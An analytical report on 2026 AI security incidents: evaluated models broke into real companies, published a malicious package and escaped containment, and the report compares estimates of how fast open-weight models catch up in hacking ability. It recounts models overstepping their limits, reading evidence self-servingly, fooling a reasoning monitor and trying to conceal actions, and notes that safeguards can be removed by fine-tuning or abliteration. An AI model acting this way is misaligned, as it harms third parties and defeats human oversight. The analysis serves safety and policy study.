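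Anthropic went looking for similar cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. It began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three break-ins the next day, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made public on 30 July. Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but through a misunderstanding between the two companies they did. In August Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four cases were:

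- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
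- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the test machine shut down. It scanned about 9,000 others, broke into a real company's systems and stopped when it recognised the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then took over a machine belonging to somebody else, changed its settings and read one person's private information.

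Anthropic notified everyone affected and has been working with them on repairs. The two companies it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusion.

Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. Meta blamed an independent testing company for wrongly leaving the internet connected, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during tests, The Indian Express reported.

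| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | When the public learned of the model's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three cases | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | 9 September |

All three organisations told the public fairly quickly once they knew, within about a week in most cases. Finding out took much longer when nobody was monitoring. AISI had an alarm on its network and found out after three days, while Anthropic had no live monitoring of these tests and did not discover the January break-in for about seven months. A developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched its records.

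### How OpenAI and AISI responded

OpenAI announced a pause in model development on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

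During the pause OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, cut more of its research systems off from the internet and extended its monitoring to tests like the one that had gone wrong. It also told staff that when they get one of the most serious alerts, they should stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have changed staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

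Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Three weeks later, Anthropic published findings that its own models had behaved in a misaligned way.

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and escaped, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had upgraded its safeguards about a month earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades proved insufficient. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that the company's agents had been probing government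 websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

After this second failure, OpenAI moved frontier training and testing into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. They found these holes after two rounds of repairs, so others may well remain.

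AISI also now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. Previously, they allowed it by default in hacking tests. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and it will check that tasks have a permitted solution. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. However, a model tested without internet access may look less capable than it is, because real attackers have that access.

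### Careless tests or misaligned models

Many people who read about these incidents blamed the testers. Country News said the AISI case showed how lax the safeguards around testing are. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, argues that the findings show autonomy causes trouble without proper oversight, not that agents are inherently malicious. Anthropic initially took a similar view. In July it judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything around them was simulated.

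This explanation fits several cases well. Anthropic, AISI and Meta's testing company all left an internet connection open, and the models were doing what hacking exercises require. In some AISI runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 case, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

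Hugging Face detected the attack itself, published before OpenAI did and called in the FBI. This makes it hard to believe the theory, which Out-Law attributes to some commentators, that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, it said, and it now judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models had read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic based this partly on experiments with the Mythos 5 case:

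1. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions.
2. It rewound the record to the moment when the model settled on publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model now acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead just as often, in roughly 45%.
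3. It inserted a flat statement that the target was a live system on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

I think the second experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, because correcting the supposed mistake didn't change what it did. The method has weaknesses. Other AI models did the grading, and each replay started partway through, so the model may just have been continuing what it had begun. Anthropic found evidence of this tendency. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

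One of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July was that its newest model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original incident by chance.

The two explanations are compatible. A secure test environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but a well-behaved model would also have stopped in an insecure one. Carelessness explains less of the OpenAI case, where the agents had to break through barriers that engineers had built and tested. Those agents were trying to get better scores on the test they had been given, so "rogue" is a poor word for their behavior if it means having aims of their own. But they did more than narrowly pursue their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found agents that knowingly risked failing in order to gather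 information for the group.

The evidence on whether newer models overstep less is mixed. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, all the models correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also did better in the company's decoy test, where it never attacked the decoys. But in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install, GPT-6 Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned activity than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests involve different temptations, and Astra may have learned to resist only one of them.

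Monitoring cannot fully substitute for good behaviour. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old records, those that can block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. However, a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic stresses that the models in its four cases never tried to hide what they had done, but Mythos 5 did try to in the AISI case, which Anthropic had not yet assessed.

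### Attacks by people using AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* describes about 30 attacks on companies and governments, in which AI did as much as 80–90% of the work. According to Smith (2025), Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

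Unlike the models in the 2026 tests, Claude was used by people who meant to attack. Anthropic's misuse protections did not prevent the campaign from starting, but Anthropic runs Claude itself, so it could see the activity and disrupt it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Such reports include only the misuse that the developer catches.

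By autumn 2026, attackers had tools that gave no single developer such a view. In October somebody broke into the European Commission's systems, reportedly with Artex, a program that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. Attackers also hit the Canadian government and a UK government department in 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers built many of these attack programs to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, but attackers now run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

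The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, but made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An agent may find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected service that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. The agency added that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the programs are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

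These attacks were therefore much less sophisticated than the models' attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network. Noisy tools also make the "marked rise" hard to interpret. Some of it may reflect how easily defenders recognise Artex attacks, and the agency might miss quieter AI-assisted attacks entirely.

Other evidence also points to slower change than the tests might suggest. AI has helped people find far more software flaws, and companies have issued far more patches, but as of 22 September nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025.

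Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited will double if the total does, from under 700 to about 1,400. The figure also leaves out much of what the NCSC described, such as passwords left in public files, which are not software flaws and so don't appear in the records. But defenders find and fix many of the new flaws before anyone can exploit them. Counts of flaws are therefore a weak guide to how much damage attackers are doing, and could overstate or understate it. The NCSC's report is more direct evidence because it comes from people who respond to attacks, though it would be more useful with numbers.

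### How much of the harm people could repair

The incidents meet the first two conditions for an unrepairable failure in cybersecurity. Models can break into real systems, and they have done so both when nobody asked them to attack those systems and when people bypassed or avoided the safeguards to use them for attacks. Developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards in the tests, so the break-ins during testing are not evidence that a released model would do the same in ordinary use. OpenAI found that running a model with the setup customers use could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

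Most of the damage from the models' own break-ins was repairable. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. OpenAI rebuilt its cluster, locked away the weights of the research model, reported the flaws in the shared service to its maker and worked with the maker on patches. Some of the harm was permanent, because private data can't be made secret again once strangers have read or copied it. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Any secrets that the spies obtained in 2025 can't be made secret again either. These losses are serious for the people concerned, but they are far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and societies have coped with worse data thefts for decades.

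The record on correcting mistakes is less encouraging. OpenAI's first set of repairs failed within five weeks, although the company had strong reasons to get them right and needed nobody's permission to act. The companies did learn from one another, however. Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI identify its models as the attackers. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic found break-ins that the victims had missed. This is roughly how a rehearsal period should work, except that it depended on each organisation choosing to publish. A legal duty to search test records and report the findings would reduce that dependence, and governments could try one now at little risk.

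The harm also stayed small partly by chance. The systems that installed Mythos 5's package seem to have belonged to security companies, which were expecting malware. In the AISI case, one maintainer distrusted a stranger's code and did not accept it. Had the maintainer accepted the change, the malicious code could have reached the project's users before anyone at AISI saw the alert. AISI said that several of its cases narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

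## What the absence of a catastrophe so far can show

The strongest argument that the low-stakes period hasn't ended is that nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to a frontier model. Since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, developers have released a long series of more capable models. According to this argument, if these models were as dangerous as their developers' declarations imply, somebody would have used one to kill many people by now.

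### Whether the premise still holds

As of early December 2026, AI has not enabled a catastrophic attack of any kind that developers' thresholds cover. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come and makes nine predictions about how it may happen. But two events from February show that this claim needs careful wording.

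On 28 February two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Pentagon's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, recommended attacking it, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

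Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude was used to summarise documents, and blames the analysts who failed to record that the site had become a school. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

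The death toll at Minab exceeds the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the strike could count as a catastrophe if we include every death to which a frontier model may have contributed. On present evidence, though, the main fault was an outdated record that people trusted too much, and the strike required none of the dangerous abilities that developers test for.

The other event was a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada on 10 February, when an 18-year-old killed eight people. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the killer used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations in June 2025, and that the province claims the company's leaders overruled staff who wanted to tell the police. If the courts agree, OpenAI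 ignored a warning that might have saved lives. But people carried out school shootings long before chatbots existed, so the case is weak evidence about what frontier models add to the risk.

It is still true that nobody has publicly traced a mass killing to an ability that only a frontier model could have supplied, but the broader claim that AI has killed nobody does not hold.

### Ability in tests and power in the world

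In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for the absence of a catastrophe so far. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products through society. They argue that each stage has its own pace, and that institutions and regulators slow the last stage most where mistakes are dangerous. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. They think power, meaning the ability to change things in the world, is what matters for safety, and that a high test score does not confer it.

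For misuse, this means that an attacker with an excellent model still needs materials, practical skill and a way past the defences. The novices who gained little from AI in the Active Site laboratory trial fit this pattern, and so do some real terrorists. Antonia Jülich of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, for a study described in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Both of the group's factions had set up AI units and used chatbots to plan attacks and build stronger explosives. One faction also asked for help copying motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Jülich concluded that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", though some members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

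Terrorism researchers also mostly expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, reject both panic and complacency. They think scattered groups and lone attackers will benefit most from tools that make attacks easier to plan.

A weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that the delays are mainly institutional. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it relies on a model, while a criminal needs only access. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC made a similar point in September. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad automated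 fix can cause the outage they were trying to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Slow adoption can therefore leave defenders behind without slowing attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test against new models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they find it strange that people came round to their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis doesn't depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it either. Their position is consistent, but a government can't use it to predict when the remaining barriers will stop being enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether the barriers are real.

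### How much 18 quiet months can rule out

Surgeons face the same problem when they have performed an operation many times without a death and want to know how dangerous it might still be. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the highest risk reasonably compatible with that record is about 3/*n*. After 100 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

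The same reasoning works for years instead of operations:

1. Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.
2. Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would produce so quiet a period less than 5% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the highest rate they would accept is 3/*T*.
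3. From 22 May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, to 5 December 2026 is 562 days, or about 1.54 years.
4. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 1.54, or about 1.9 catastrophes a year.

So the absence of a catastrophe so far cannot by itself rule out a rate of nearly two AI-caused catastrophes a year. Lowering that upper limit to one a decade would take 30 years without a catastrophe.

The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the whole period as equally dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, only on 3 September 2026. If the danger began then, there have been 93 days without a catastrophe, and the upper limit is about 12 a year. A complicated attack also takes time to prepare, so some consequences of models already released may not have appeared yet.

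### Comparing two hypotheses

The figure of 1.9 a year is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and hardly anyone believes it is the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions. It recommends openly stating what is already known as a probability, then updating it with the data.

Suppose that catastrophes happen once a decade on average (0.1 a year) if the low-stakes period has ended, and once a century (0.01 a year) if it hasn't. Both rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

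The chance of going 1.54 years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.154), or 85.7%, if the low-stakes period has ended, and e^(−0.0154), or 98.5%, if it hasn't. The second figure is only 98.5 ÷ 85.7, or about 1.15, times the first. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the period has ended at 85.7 ÷ (85.7 + 98.5), or about 47%, down from 50%.

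The result depends heavily on how dangerous a closed window is assumed to be. The table keeps the rate for an open window at 0.01 and the starting belief at 50%.

| Assumed catastrophes a year if the window has closed | Chance of 1.54 quiet years | Belief that it has closed, after the quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 32% |
| 1 | 21% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |

Anyone who predicted in May 2025 that catastrophes would soon happen every few months was almost certainly wrong. But someone can think the low-stakes period has ended without expecting catastrophes that often. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is still about 39%, a risk few governments would accept from any other technology. It would take about 26 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour a rate of 0.01 a year over 0.1 by a factor of ten, which is far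 longer than anyone can wait before deciding on rules.

### Quiet that depends on safeguards

The calculation treats the rate as a property of AI models, but the rate also depends on what people do to prevent attacks. Suppose models without safeguards would lead to two catastrophes a year, and safeguards stop 95% of them, which leaves 0.1 a year. Or suppose shortages of skill and materials would keep the rate at 0.1 with or without safeguards. In either case, there would probably have been no catastrophe since May 2025. But removing the safeguards would make catastrophes 20 times as frequent in the first case and change nothing in the second. So if safeguards have worked, models could be very dangerous without them even though no catastrophe has happened.

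It is unclear how well safeguards have worked. According to Jülich, ISIS trainers taught Boko Haram commanders to get round chatbots' filters. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that US government investigators also got leading chatbots to help plan attacks. Safeguards that can be bypassed like this probably don't fully explain the absence of a catastrophe, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on other barriers. The most obvious barrier is that very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and neither tests nor filters measure this. But developers put their strongest protections on biological weapons, so the failure of ordinary filters against conventional attacks is weak evidence of how well those protections work.

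A regulator who relaxed safeguards because no catastrophe had happened would be assuming that the risk would stay low with weaker ones. If that assumption were wrong, the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

### What near misses add

Near misses can provide information sooner because there are more of them. Airlines learn from aircraft that pass too close to each other as well as from crashes. Five near misses in 1.54 years is about 3.2 a year. If one in 50 turns into a catastrophe, the expected rate of catastrophes is about 0.065 a year, and if one in 1,000 does, it is about 0.003. Aviation authorities can estimate that fraction from decades of records, but nobody knows it even roughly for AI.

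The events are also hard to count. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Some of those plotters might have found the same material with a search engine. Police could still count such a plot as a near miss, but it would be weak evidence about AI.

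Under a broader definition, the record so far is not clean. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) calls the chatbots' role "pivotal" and counts the resulting deaths as harm that has already happened. It is an entry in an incident monitor that labels some of its text as AI-generated.

Developers' misuse reports add cases that never reached the police, but they often leave out how close anyone came to succeeding. Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, draws on the report that Anthropic published in September. That report covers attempts to develop biological weapons, and people in Yemen who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to work on a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Elgan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the report describes attempts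 to develop biological weapons, not finished ones.

The break-ins of 2026 are the best-documented near misses because the organisations responsible had full records. They are good evidence that test environments and monitoring fail, which makes a larger failure of the same kind more believable. But none of them came close to killing thousands of people, and they provide almost no evidence about biological attacks.

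Near misses also tend to direct attention to whatever has nearly happened before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. The name comes from the Roman poet, who remarked that any river looks huge to someone who has never seen a bigger one. The paper proposes that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios of catastrophe, and combine these with quantitative work. Scenarios can identify a disaster that no incident record contains, though they can't show how likely it is.

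### Earlier warnings that proved exaggerated

Sceptics can also point out that developers have warned about their models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs of plausible text, and withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. People soon had access to far more powerful models, and GPT-2 now looks harmless.

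The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to distrust a developer's forecast made without test results. It is weaker evidence that today's warnings are wrong, because they also rest on tests and incidents. OpenAI was guessing in 2019 how people might use a text generator, whereas in 2026 AISI watched two models take over a hardened network, and models broke into real companies. Warnings about biological weapons are closer to the GPT-2 case, because nobody has shown that a current model enables a novice to make one.

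The consequences of being wrong also differ. A flood of fake articles is unpleasant, but people can see it and respond, so GPT-2 was suitable for trial and error. There would be no such chance if a model helped someone start an epidemic. Developers also haven't always erred on the side of alarm, since OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face.

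## How fast dangerous abilities reach freely downloadable models

OpenAI could not take back the full version of GPT-2 after publishing it. That didn't matter with such a weak model, but it would with one that can take over a company's network. Monitoring and restricted access keep the stakes low only while every model with a dangerous ability is closed, meaning that its developer runs it and decides who may use it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone with enough computing power can use it without those safeguards. The open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, therefore limits how long a developer's safeguards can protect people. For hacking, estimates from 2026 put the lag at roughly four to seven months.

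### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's computers, so the developer can look for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair a filter when somebody finds a way round it, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Other people can then copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

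Refusal training remains in a model's weights after release, but users can undo it. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples in which it complies, or use abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

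A new rule won't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and those copies may become more dangerous because users can train them further or give them better tools.

Open weights also have benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and study it in ways that a closed model doesn't allow. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Victims of an attack may also need them, as Hugging Face found when the filters on American models hindered its clean-up.

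### Measurements of the lag

To measure the lag, evaluators test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases. AISI used its simulated networks and 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. On The Last Ones, the weakly defended company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two comparisons. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

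In a separate test, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined index of hacking ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the lag behind closed models in general ability was around three months in October 2025 and has averaged four months since January 2026.

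AISI's newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, a lag of four to five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", while the hacking ability of downloadable models had risen.

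*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first had the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to when Kimi's weights became public.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
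| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |

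### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is timing. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it shrinks. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. An evaluator who measures just before a big open release will report a much longer lag than one who measures just after it.

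The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished, but by only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to well-known tests, or the answers may have got into the training data. Either possibility is a reason to trust AISI's private tasks more than a public index.

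AISI also found a longer lag on whole attacks than on short tasks. It treats the whole-attack figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, general progress on agents will remove it, even if no one is trying to improve models' hacking skills.

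Whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability probably depends on the model. Epoch AI's and Raschka's figures imply that it does, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

Raschka's method counts only publicly available closed models, and he notes that labs may have privately reached the same scores earlier. Anthropic, for instance, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. Counting from the day a closed model first had the ability would make the lag longer. For network defenders, the useful starting point is the day they could first use the closed model, because they couldn't prepare with it before then.

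### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

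| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% is an average reported by The Decoder. The row on running the attacker's own code matters most because that is the most severe result an exploit can have. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, so its true success rate on flaws of this kind was probably below about 7%.

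Kimi K3 did, however, complete The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, and a model with downloadable weights did the same three to four months later. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so Kimi K3 may have been about as reliable as Mythos Preview or much less so. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work. The institutes called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

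Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about a month after the assessment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. According to Vonk's account of their results, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a second test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4%, Mythos Preview at 6% and the earlier GLM-5.2 at none.

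Other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a large step, which matters because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unrestricted rivals as dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the model on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For six recent versions of Firefox, the model worked out what each fix repaired and built a web page that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords, using about $1,000 of computing per version. Even a company that installs every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed, because the fixes were public before the updates arrived.

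Complete attacks remained harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading closed models.

### How much the lag is worth to defenders

Some commentators think the spread of open-weight models has made it pointless to restrict closed ones. Uren (2026) made this case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June after the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep strong hacking tools away from attackers.

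Later events suggest that he was early. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and the first downloadable model known to match its exploits was GLM-5.3, in late August. In between, according to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The restriction gave defenders between four and five months, which is useful to a software company that can fix its products in weeks but of little use to a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade.

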